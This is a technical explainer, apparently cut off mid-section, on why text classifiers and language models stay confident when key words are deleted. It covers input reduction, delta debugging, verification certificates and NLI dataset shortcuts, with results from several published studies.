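# Under-sensitivity of text models to deleted words, and how their behaviour under deletion is certified

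## Text classifiers, deleted words and certificates

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, and gives each class a probability. Most classifiers today are neural networks. The probability of a prediction often does not fall when the words that justify it are deleted, although one would expect it to. *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (Welbl, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a classifier was used to determine whether the sentence "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy" follows from "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy". The classifier gave "yes" a probability of 86.4%. After the researchers deleted some words from the second sentence, that probability rose to 91.9%.

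The rise is only 5.5 percentage points, but there should have been no rise at all, because the claim had not changed and the evidence for it had shrunk. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, had already found the same behaviour in several kinds of network, using a search that removes words one after another. Such searches can find failures but cannot establish that a text has none, because even a short text has thousands of possible deletions. A certificate addresses this by proving, for one given text, that a stated property holds under every deletion in some set.

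### From words to probabilities

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each word with a vector, a list of numbers that it or an earlier network has learned. It then merges these vectors into a single vector for the whole text. The simplest way is to add them up. The classifier in the opening example, a decomposable attention model, compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other before adding up the results. Its last layers turn the sums into one score per class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative.

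A function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the scores for three classes are 3, 1 and 0 (invented numbers). The softmax turns these into probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. If deleting a few words changes the scores to 2, −1 and −2, the probability of the first class rises to 93.6%. Its score fell, but the other scores fell further, and the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. So a deletion can raise the probability of the network's answer without increasing the support for it.

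The confidence of a classifier is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. Feng and colleagues warn that a network's confidence is not a robust estimate of its uncertainty, so a confidence of 91.9% does not reliably mean "right about 92 times in 100". The calculation has no step that checks whether the input still makes sense. When a word is deleted, its vector drops out of the sums and the rest of the calculation runs as before. The network therefore produces three probabilities that add up to 100% whether the input is a full sentence or the single word "dancing".

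### Natural language inference

The task in the opening example is natural language inference (NLI). The classifier receives a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair according to whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Here the premise is the sentence about the blue shirt, and the right label is entailment.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first large dataset for the task, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 crowd workers read photo captions without seeing the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors"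 as an example of entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction.

Photo captions are short and concrete, which makes SNLI fairly easy. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore collected 433,000 further pairs for the Multi-Genre corpus, MNLI, from ten genres of written and spoken English, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls. MNLI premises average 22.3 words, against 14.1 in SNLI. Williams and colleagues also tested a simple classifier on both datasets. It represents each sentence by the sum of its word vectors and so ignores word order. It labelled 80.6% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, only about six points below one of the best networks of the day, and about 65% of the MNLI pairs. The SNLI result suggests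 that a model can score 80% on that dataset with little understanding of the sentences.

Bowman and colleagues had five people label each of about 57,000 SNLI pairs, and all five agreed on only 58% of them. A model should not be completely confident about many of these pairs, even when no words have been deleted.

Welbl and colleagues chose NLI because its texts are comparatively short, its datasets large and its labels few, which makes it easier to prove something about every possible deletion. Each example also has two texts, so words can be deleted from one while the other is left alone. Feng and colleagues deleted words from the hypothesis, which changes the claim, whereas Welbl and colleagues mainly deleted words from the premise, which removes evidence but leaves the claim unchanged.

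The choice does date the work. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that among the papers announcing large language models, only the one for GPT-3 had reported a score on an NLI benchmark. They then ran six open models on five such benchmarks. The best models reached 80–90% on some, but none exceeded 70% on a dataset designed to be difficult for the best models of its time. When the researchers read 40 MNLI errors made by the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, they found some ambiguity in every one. These accuracies are for complete texts, so they don't show how the newer models respond to deletion.

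### Over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity

A classifier can respond wrongly to a changed text in two ways. The better-known failure is over-sensitivity, where the prediction changes after an edit that preserves the meaning, such as swapping two letters or rephrasing a sentence. The opening example shows under-sensitivity, where words that matter are removed or changed but the prediction or its confidence fails to respond.

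Jia and Liang (2017) drew this distinction in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, before the term "under-sensitivity" came into use. They called the problem "overstability" and contrasted it with the familiar weakness of image classifiers, which may take a picture for a different object after a little invisible noise is added. A reading system may instead treat "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" as equivalent to a sentence with a different person and a different year.

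To expose this, Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to the end of paragraphs that systems had to answer questions about. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The added sentence gave the jersey number of a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the system's answer changed from John Elway, which was correct, to Jeff Dean. Such sentences cut the average F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) across sixteen published systems from 75% to 36%.

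A system that changes its answer because of an irrelevant sentence looks over-sensitive if judged only by its outputs. Jia and Liang attributed the change to the system's insensitivity to differences that mattered, since it could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. Over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity can therefore occur in the same network, and one can cause the other.

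*Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, by Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, uses the newer term for the same kind of task. Its attack looks for changes to a question that alter its meaning but lead the system to give its old answer with an even higher probability. Deletion is a particularly clean way to study the problem because the possible changes to a text are all the ways of leaving words out, so no one has to judge which substitute words to try.

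Ordinary evaluation tends to miss under-sensitivity because it measures accuracy, the share of complete test texts that a classifier labels correctly. A network that reacts to only two or three telltale words can score well as long as those words keep appearing with the right label.

### Testing and proving

One can test a classifier for this failure by deleting words from a text and running the network on what remains. A single deletion that raises the confidence shows that the failure exists for that text, but a thousand that don't raise it can't rule the failure out, because the next one might. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." They explain that testing gives a lower bound on the number of inputs that cause failure,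 whereas a security guarantee needs an upper bound.

For very short texts, one can avoid the problem by checking every possible deletion. Each word is either kept or deleted, so a text of *n* words has 2ⁿ versions, counting the full text and the empty one. A typical SNLI premise of 14 words has 16,384 versions, which a computer can check quickly. A text of 22 words, about the MNLI average, has more than four million. The experiments of Welbl and colleagues allowed for premises of up to 48 words, and a 48-word premise has about 281 trillion versions.

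A proof has to cover all of these versions without running the network on each. It starts from a specification, which *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) defines as a relationship that must hold between a network's inputs and its outputs. For the opening example, the specification might be that the probability of entailment stays at or below 86.4% no matter which premise words are deleted. A program called a verifier then tries to prove this for that one pair of sentences, and each other pair needs its own proof.

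Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every statement it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true statement true. Completeness alone is of little use, since a program that always answers "true" is complete. Given enough time, a verifier that is both sound and complete settles every question, and in practice "complete verification" means this combination.

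Complete verifiers can be slow because the problem they solve is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. Many use branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into easier parts, tries a quick proof on each part, and splits again wherever the proof fails. For deletions, a natural first split would separate the versions of the text that keep the first word from those that drop it. If the quick proofs keep failing, the verifier ends up checking every version separately.

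Incomplete verification skips the splitting. The verifier calculates a ceiling that the probability cannot exceed under any deletion, for instance by propagating lower and upper bounds for every value through the network. Suppose the original confidence is 86.4% and the highest value that any deletion produces is 84%. If the calculated ceiling is 85%, the proof succeeds. If it is 97%, the verifier has to answer "unknown", although the property is true. *FAME* (2026) attributes this "don't know" outcome to bounds that are too loose. In the opening example, the ceiling could never be below 91.9%, because a deletion reaches that figure. An "unknown" can therefore mean either a real failure or a loose bound.

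Incomplete methods offer speed in return. Welbl and colleagues point out that these methods scale to larger networks than complete methods do, and are fast enough to run during training, so that a network can learn to be easy to verify.

Current tools combine these approaches. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen of them. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, got none for "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds with branch and bound. SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal entrant that came ninth, searches for a counterexample, tries incomplete bounds if it finds none, and stops if those fail too.

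Text was a small part of the competition. The one benchmark for classifying sentences uses a network with 30 input values and about 4,000 parameters (its adjustable numbers). Llama 3.1 405B has roughly a hundred million times as many parameters.

Even a sound proof normally concerns the network as a mathematical function of real numbers, while the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds. A certificate therefore covers the deployed program only as far as that program computes what the proof assumes. Szász and colleagues give an example in standard double-precision arithmetic, rounding down, where 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. They built networks with hidden behaviour that such differences trigger, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the output of the deployed version correctly. They sabotaged these networks deliberately, and an ordinary classifier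 is unlikely to go wrong so badly.

### Two guarantees under one name

"Robustness to deletion" can mean two nearly opposite things. For Welbl and colleagues, a classifier is robust on a given text if no deletion makes it more confident in its original prediction. They worry about networks that respond too little. *Text-CRS* (2023) uses "certified robustness to word deletion" to mean a guarantee that the predicted class stays the same when an attacker deletes up to a certain number of words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2025) also certifies classifiers against edits to a text, and obtains its certificates by deleting words at random. This line of work addresses networks that respond too much, so a prediction that survives the loss of several words counts as a success.

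## Searching for the words a model does not need

Feng and colleagues came across under-sensitivity while studying ways to explain a network's predictions. One common explanation is a heatmap, which shades each word of a text according to its importance for the prediction. If the most heavily shaded words determine the prediction, deleting the others should leave a short text that still makes sense. When the researchers tried this, the remaining text was mostly nonsense, yet the networks classified it as they had the original.

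### Input reduction

Their method, input reduction, starts with a score for every word. To score a word, one deletes it, runs the network again and sees how far the probability of the original prediction falls:

$$\text{score of word } i = P(\text{full text}) - P(\text{text without word } i)$$

*P* is the probability the network assigns to its full-text prediction when it is given the text in brackets. If deleting a word lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the word scores 0.3. A negative score means the deletion raised the probability.

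Computing exact scores for a text of *n* words takes *n* extra runs. Feng and colleagues used a faster estimate based on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the probability changes as each number in a word's vector changes. Multiplying each number by its rate and adding up the products estimates how far the probability would fall if the whole vector shrank to zero. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce the estimates for all the words. The method relies on a linear approximation of the network, but it led to the same words being deleted as the exact scores did.

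Input reduction deletes the lowest-scoring word, rescores the remaining words, and repeats until the next deletion would change the prediction. Rescoring is necessary because the scores are unstable. In a question about which company won free advertisement through a contest, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third.

The experiments covered SNLI and two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and VQA. In SQuAD, the network answers a question by selecting text from a paragraph, and in VQA it answers a question about an image. The researchers shortened only the hypothesis or the question and left the premise, paragraph or image unchanged.

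One SQuAD paragraph says that two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, trained at San Jose State's practice facility and Stanford University respectively. The network was asked where the Broncos practised, and it answered "Stanford University" at every step below. It gives one probability to the first word of its answer and another to the last.

| Question | First word | Last word | Deleted next |
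|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

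The search deleted "Broncos" first, although it is the only word in the question that identifies the team. If confidence is the product of the two probabilities, it rose from 0.80 to 0.81 after that deletion, so "Broncos" scores about −0.01. Confidence dropped noticeably only when the search deleted "Where".

A heatmap of the original question would have shown this fault, because it would have left "Broncos" unshaded. Feng and colleagues point out that in other cases the problem appears only after several deletions, and the scores for the full text do not show it.

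Always deleting the lowest-scoring word tries only one sequence of deletions, which may leave more words than necessary. To find the shortest reduced inputs, the researchers added a beam search, which followed several candidates at once and could delete any of the five least important words, with fewer choices as the text got shorter. The remaining text averaged 2.27 words for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA.

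Input reduction shortened the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the network's confidence in the correct answer rose from 78% to 91%. It shortened the SNLI hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing". The network still labelled it a contradiction of a premise about a man and woman dancing in the street, but its confidence fell from 97.7% to 70.6%. Input reduction only requires that the prediction stay the same, so it also finds cases like this one, where the network responded to the deletions to some extent. Overall, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

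### What people can do with the remaining words

A text of two well-chosen words might still be adequate, so Feng and colleagues tested reduced texts on crowd workers. They took 200 examples per task that the network had got right and gave the full versions to one group and the reduced versions to another. They also showed workers each original with two shortened versions, one from input reduction and one with the same number of words deleted at random, and asked which shortened version they preferred.

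| Task | Human accuracy, full text (%) | Human accuracy, reduced (%) | Preferred to random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6 |

The networks answered all of these reduced inputs correctly. People's accuracy fell by more than half on SQuAD and on the entailment pairs. The neutral pairs are much weaker evidence, because people's accuracy on them hardly changed. Workers would produce that result if they chose "neutral" whenever a fragment made no sense.

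Feng and colleagues describe the workers' preferences as almost fifty-fifty. That fits SQuAD and two of the SNLI classes, but workers preferred the reduced questions for VQA and leaned towards the random deletions for SNLI's entailment class.

### Other networks and other texts

The effect occurs in more than one network. Feng and colleagues used a network called BiMPM to produce the reduced SNLI hypotheses. When they gave fifty of these from each class to the decomposable attention model, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time.

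Welbl and colleagues then measured how much of the premise they could delete without lowering the decomposable attention model's confidence, which is a stricter condition than keeping the label. For 20% of the SNLI test set, a beam search found such deletions that removed 78% or more of the premise words, for example 11 of 14. The true share is at least 20% and may be higher, because the search may have missed some deletions.

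These networks were fairly small and, unlike later ones, had not first been trained on large amounts of general text. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated input reduction with BERT and XLNet, which had both been trained this way. SQuAD questions shrank from an average of 11.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2.3 and 2.7 respectively, and the results on five other datasets were similar. For 85% of the SQuAD questions, BERT was more confident when given the reduced question than the original. The most common reduced question in SQuAD was the empty one, at 40%.

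Longpre and colleagues also tested people, who gave exactly the right answer to 82% of the full questions, 32% of BERT's reduced questions and 26% of XLNet's. With random deletions of the same length, they answered 17% exactly right. The remaining words therefore carry slightly more information than a random selection, but far too little to justify the networks' confidence.

### Delta debugging for prompts

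Programmers have long had a tool for a similar job. Delta debugging began as a way to shrink bug reports for the Mozilla browser, which often contained long web pages that had little to do with the crash, as *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) recounts. Its minimising algorithm, ddmin, needs only a test that tells whether a shorter input still has the same effect:

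1. Split the text into two parts.
2. Test each part alone. If one of them preserves the output, discard the rest and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, delete one part at a time and test what remains. If a deletion preserves the output, make it permanent and go back to step 2 with one part fewer (but at least two).
4. If no deletion works, split the text into twice as many parts and go back to step 2. Stop when the parts are as small as they can be and none can go.

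The result is "1-minimal", meaning that deleting any single remaining unit would change the output. Deleting two at once might still preserve it, so a 1-minimal text need not be the shortest possible. The method is quick because it can discard large parts early. *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification* (2021) applied the method to networks that analyse computer programs. On one task it tried just over 350 shortened versions per program, and about 33 of them kept the original prediction.

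In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used ddmin on few-shot prompts, which show a language model worked examples of a task before the actual request. The task was to turn programming instructions into logical expressions. They shortened one 1,749-character text and tested every version on two requests. They counted a deletion as harmless only if the model gave the same logical expressions as with the full text for both requests, and did so again in a repeat run.

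They tested six open models, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, at two levels of output randomness. On average, 65.3% of the characters could be deleted, ranging from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. Labels such as "P1" and "C3" tended to remain, while explanations of how one example related to the next were mostly deleted. These numbers all come from a single text and two requests, so they don't show how much of a typical prompt is dispensable.

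Ordinary prose can shrink by a similar amount. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used the language model Pythia-6.9B to continue 208 passages from Wikipedia. They then deleted tokens from each passage one at a time, as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. On average, they could delete 61% of the tokens.

### Redundant text and missing evidence

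These results are weaker evidence of a fault than the "Broncos" path, although they look similar. Deleting words without changing the output is a problem only if the remaining text no longer supports that output. The examples in a few-shot prompt repeat the same format, and the experiment left the request intact. A model that can infer the format from a fragment of one example still has the information it needs, and its answer is still right. In contrast, after "Broncos" is deleted, the question no longer distinguishes between the two possible answers in the paragraph, so a probability of about 0.9 for either is unjustified.

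Alfageeh and colleagues also recorded only whether the output stayed the same, so a model would have passed their test even if its confidence in that output had fallen sharply.

Deleting words sometimes improves a model's accuracy. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, shortened a well-known instruction to reason step by step. The shortened version, "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", raised InstructGPT's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 81.5% to 86.7%.

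Some of the Wikipedia cases are harder to judge. One passage contained the words "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and the model continued with "of which would come from the Treasury". It gave the same continuation when the words "the Government for" were deleted. A reader would then have little reason to expect the Treasury, unless the passage had mentioned the government earlier.

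All of these experiments searched for deletions that leave the output unchanged. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) instead deleted words by a fixed rule. The mildest version removed articles, prepositions and other small words from the prompt, and a stricter one left only nouns and numbers. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on five benchmarks. Accuracy fell as the rule got stricter, to single digits in the worst cases. So current models do generally react to missing words, and under-sensitivity occurs with particular deletions that one usually has to search for.

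### Are reduced inputs a fair test?

Networks learn from complete sentences. Hardly anyone asks the question "did", so a network has had no opportunity to learn how to respond to it. The input lies outside the training distribution, and one could argue that the network's confidence on it means very little.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the most careful version of this objection. They imagine a network that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. The word is then replaced with a placeholder that never appeared in training. The network's output for the placeholder can't reflect anything in the training data, so it depends largely on the network's random starting weights and the designers' settings. An explanation that uses this output will mislead people, because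 they expect it to reflect what the network has learned.

The objection does limit what one can conclude from a reduced input. A network may answer the input "did" with 91% confidence without having learned to treat "did" as evidence. But under-sensitivity is the narrower claim that the confidence did not fall when the evidence was deleted. Hase and colleagues themselves concede that when a single trained network's confidence changes after a deletion, the deletion unambiguously caused the change. The same reasoning applies when the confidence does not change.

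Some reduced inputs are close to ordinary text. "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" lacks one word, and a hurried user could easily type it. Feng and colleagues make this point when they contrast their examples with the images of pure noise that also fool neural networks.

The random numbers a network starts training with partly affect which words survive, but much of the result is stable across training runs. Longpre and colleagues measured the word overlap between reduced questions from different runs and found it was 57.1%, against 13.8% for random deletions.

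Training can also make reduced inputs familiar to a model. Hase and colleagues trained BERT on every example twice, once in full and once with at least half of the words removed at random, keeping the same label. They then searched at random for small sets of words that kept the model's confidence high. On SNLI, an ordinary BERT was on average 1.5 percentage points more confident on the best sets they found than on the full text. After the new training, it was 15.4 points less confident on the best sets than on the full text. The unfamiliarity of reduced inputs therefore seems to explain much of the SNLI effect.

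It explains much less on other datasets. On Evidence Inference, the best sets raised the confidence by 17.1 points before the new training and by 12.7 points after it. On MultiRC, the figures were 7.4 and 6.0. These datasets pair a question with a longer document, and Hase and colleagues deleted words only from the document. Some of the rise may be reasonable, since a document can contain passages that count against the right answer, and deleting those ought to raise the confidence.

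Experiments on images give direct evidence that the surviving fragments contain real patterns. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) reduced small photographs to the 5% of pixels that mattered most to a network. The fragments look meaningless to people, but new networks trained only on them classified test images reduced in the same way almost as accurately as networks classify full images. Carter and colleagues note that Feng and colleagues did not run this check for text. The image fragments also transferred poorly to other networks. One network classified its own fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but three others reached only 26–29% on the same fragments.

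### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no violation can't rule one out, because it tries only a few of the possible deletions. A search that deletes one word at a time from a 14-word premise, scoring each candidate exactly, runs the network on at most 105 of the 16,383 possible shortened versions. A beam of ten candidates raises that limit to 1,050.

A search that always makes the least damaging next deletion can miss versions that matter. Take the premise "She never failed to win" and the hypothesis "She won". Deleting "never" should lower the probability of entailment, and deleting "failed" might too. Deleting both leaves "She to win", and a network that relies mainly on matching words might give entailment a higher probability for this version than for the original. The search may never reach it, because it would first have to delete one of the two words alone.

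Delta debugging has the same weakness. *WheaCha* (2021) points out that it assumes monotony, meaning that if part of an input triggers an effect, every larger part containing it does too. Neural networks need not behave this way. When Wang and colleagues greedily deleted tokens from a prompt in different random orders, each run stopped once no single deletion helped. The runs ended at different prompts with quite different accuracy, and most had missed a better prompt.

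The choice of search method can reverse the conclusion. Hase and colleagues gave several methods the same budget, typically 1,000 passes through the network per text. On SNLI, a gradient-guided beam search found sets of words that left an ordinary BERT 6.9 points less confident, on average, than the full text did. That result alone might suggest that the network responds properly to missing words. Random sampling, with the same budget and networks, found sets that made it 1.5 points more confident.

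For short texts, one can count the violations a search misses by trying every deletion. Welbl and colleagues did this for SNLI inputs of up to 12 tokens, using the decomposable attention model with ordinary training. Inputs that the model classified correctly and for which beam search found no violation made up 5.37% of the total. Exhaustive search lowered this to 5.13%, so beam search had missed a violation in about one in 22 of the inputs that seemed to pass. That error is small, but the inputs were short, and beam search covers a smaller share of the possible deletions as texts grow. Exhaustive search soon becomes too slow to replace it. On 300 SNLI examples, beam search took about eight minutes and exhaustive search nearly 13 hours, even with a limit of 200,000 runs per example.

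## Why predictions survive deletion

A search can show that a prediction survives deletion, but not why. Each of the four main explanations leads to a different expectation about where predictions should survive.

| Explanation | Why the prediction survives | Where it should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | Surface cues in the dataset give away the label, and the deletion leaves them in place | On texts with such cues, old or new, until the cue words go too |
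| Overconfidence | The network gives high probabilities even on meaningless text | On every dataset, whichever words remain |
| Memorisation | The training data included the test item, and a fragment is enough to recall the answer | On items in the training data, but not on new ones |
| Knowledge | The network can answer without the text | On questions about known facts, even with all the evidence deleted |

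More than one of these can apply to the same prediction.

### Hypotheses that give away the label

A shortcut is a surface cue that predicts the label without the understanding a task is meant to test. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for shortcuts by training a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, the classifier could not do the actual task, yet it labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs correctly. Always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MNLI, the classifier reached 53.9%, against 35.4% for the same baseline.

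The cues come from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. When a hypothesis had to be true, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" or "instrument". When it only might be true, they added a detail or a purpose. When it had to be false, they used a negation or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity in a photo. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their example of entailment contains two of the strongest cues, "animals" and "outdoors". Length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

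Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how strongly a single word *w* points to a label *l*:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

"Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference" measures how closely a word is tied to a label by the share of hypotheses containing the word that have that label. In SNLI, 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" and all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions. The paper also reports classifiers trained on ten datasets to predict the label from the hypothesis without the premise. On six of them, the classifiers were more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Some of these successes reflect knowledge about the world. In one dataset, for example, the classifier correctly accepted the claim that experts were sentient and rejected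 the claim that a campaign was sentient.

If the hypothesis reveals the label, a network can answer correctly without most of the premise. That would help explain why Welbl and colleagues could delete more than three quarters of the words in so many SNLI premises. Gururangan and colleagues tested the same kind of network, the decomposable attention model, on SNLI. It correctly labelled 92.4% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, but only 69.4% of the pairs that classifier had got wrong. This suggests that the network relies on cues in the hypothesis, although the second group may also contain more pairs that are ambiguous or difficult for other reasons.

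Some shortcuts need only one word of the premise. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, gave a BERT classifier the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, so adding the noun solved 15% of the remaining pairs. One premise described a boy smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". Given only "camera" from the premise, the classifier correctly chose contradiction. The most similar training examples paired children near cameras with hypotheses about crying. A premise reduced to one noun can therefore still lead to the right label, through associations in the training data that don't justify it.

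### Does the network use the cue?

A hypothesis-only classifier is a separate network trained without premises. It shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but a network trained on full premise-hypothesis pairs could learn the shortcut, the intended task, or some of both.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by editing premises. They chose 300 SNLI pairs that cue-based classifiers had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. For example, the hypothesis that a little girl was riding her ox in a desert contradicted the original premise, which put her in a lush green field, but the edited premise put her in the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same label after the edit.

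RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT, gave the new label for about 73% of the edited pairs, while a classifier that used only words and short phrases did so for 16%. RoBERTa was right on 90% of the pairs that changed from contradiction to entailment, but on only 42% of those that changed from neutral to entailment.

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues used an automatic version of the test on more datasets. They replaced each premise with one from a randomly chosen pair, which almost always makes the right label neutral. They preferred this to deleting the premise, which would have given the network unfamiliar input. They then counted how often a prediction of entailment or contradiction changed.

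On MNLI, removing the entire premise changed between 47% and 82% of these predictions, depending on the network. On RTE, an older and smaller NLI dataset, it changed at least 97%. Training can reduce this insensitivity to MNLI premises. After extra training on mismatched pairs labelled neutral, one network changed 99.7% of its predictions instead of 71.5%, with the same accuracy on ordinary pairs.

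The two studies report similar results for the base version of RoBERTa, even though they sound opposed. The model gave the right new label for 73% of the edited SNLI pairs and changed 73% of its predictions on the mismatched MNLI pairs. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but in both, RoBERTa used the premise most of the time and failed to respond properly in about a quarter of cases.

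### Confidence on meaningless text

Feng and colleagues attribute their reduced inputs mostly to overconfidence. They compare these inputs to "rubbish examples", a term from image research for inputs that belong to no class but still receive a confident prediction. Ordinary training rewards a network for giving a high probability to the right label of a real text, but never for being unsure about a text that has no right label.

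Stopping training earlier would not have fixed this problem in Feng and colleagues' SQuAD network. They ran input reduction on versions of the network saved after each pass through the training data, and the earlier versions gave similar results. If overfitting were making the problem worse, the earlier versions should have behaved better, because late in training a network can keep lowering its training error by making its probabilities more extreme, without becoming more accurate on new texts.

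Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, found the same overconfidence in RoBERTa. They made texts meaningless in nine ways, such as sorting the words alphabetically or deleting the less important half. RoBERTa's average confidence was 94.6% on the altered MNLI pairs, compared with 98.3% on the originals. They also tried three standard calibration methods, which adjust a network so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. These methods worked on ordinary texts but barely changed how often the network kept its original label on meaningless ones.

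Overconfidence explains why the probability stays high, but not why the label stays the same, because an overconfident network could be just as sure of a different label. If it chose among the three labels at random, it would repeat its original one about a third of the time. When Gupta and colleagues deleted the less important half of the words from one of the two texts, RoBERTa kept its label for 69% of the MNLI pairs and 73% of the SNLI pairs. Something in the remaining words must still have led RoBERTa to that label.

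A prediction is more likely to survive deletion when the least important words are chosen for removal. Input reduction goes further by accepting only deletions that preserve the prediction. A fixed rule for deleting words avoids both problems.

### Deleting a whole class of words

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted all words of one grammatical class, such as nouns, from both the premise and the hypothesis. A BERT classifier trained on intact MNLI pairs was correct on 83.7% of full pairs, 74.0% of pairs without verbs and 69.8% of pairs without nouns.

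Some of the remaining texts still make partial sense. Most readers could guess that "To be sure, not all are" contradicts "Every single is a". But BERT also correctly predicted entailment for the premise "The, or Where the?" and the hypothesis "The of saving", which give a reader almost no information about how they are related.

The researchers repeated the test on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose annotators had to write hypotheses that a strong network would mislabel. They did this in three rounds, against increasingly strong networks. This removes many easy cues, because the network would probably label a hypothesis correctly if its wording revealed the label. Removing nouns lowered a large RoBERTa model's accuracy from 73.8% to 43.7% in the first round. In the third round, accuracy fell from 44.4% to 32.4%, which is about what guessing would give.

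Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, extended these tests to eight large language models, four open ones that they ran themselves and four that they reached through online services. They compared the language models with fine-tuned encoders, which are networks like BERT and RoBERTa trained further on examples of the task. The language models received only an instruction to answer "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction".

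### Measuring what remains

The systems differ in accuracy on full texts, and the datasets differ in the number of labels. To compare them, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculated the share of above-chance performance that each system retained:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{deleted}} - c}{s_{\text{full}} - c}$$

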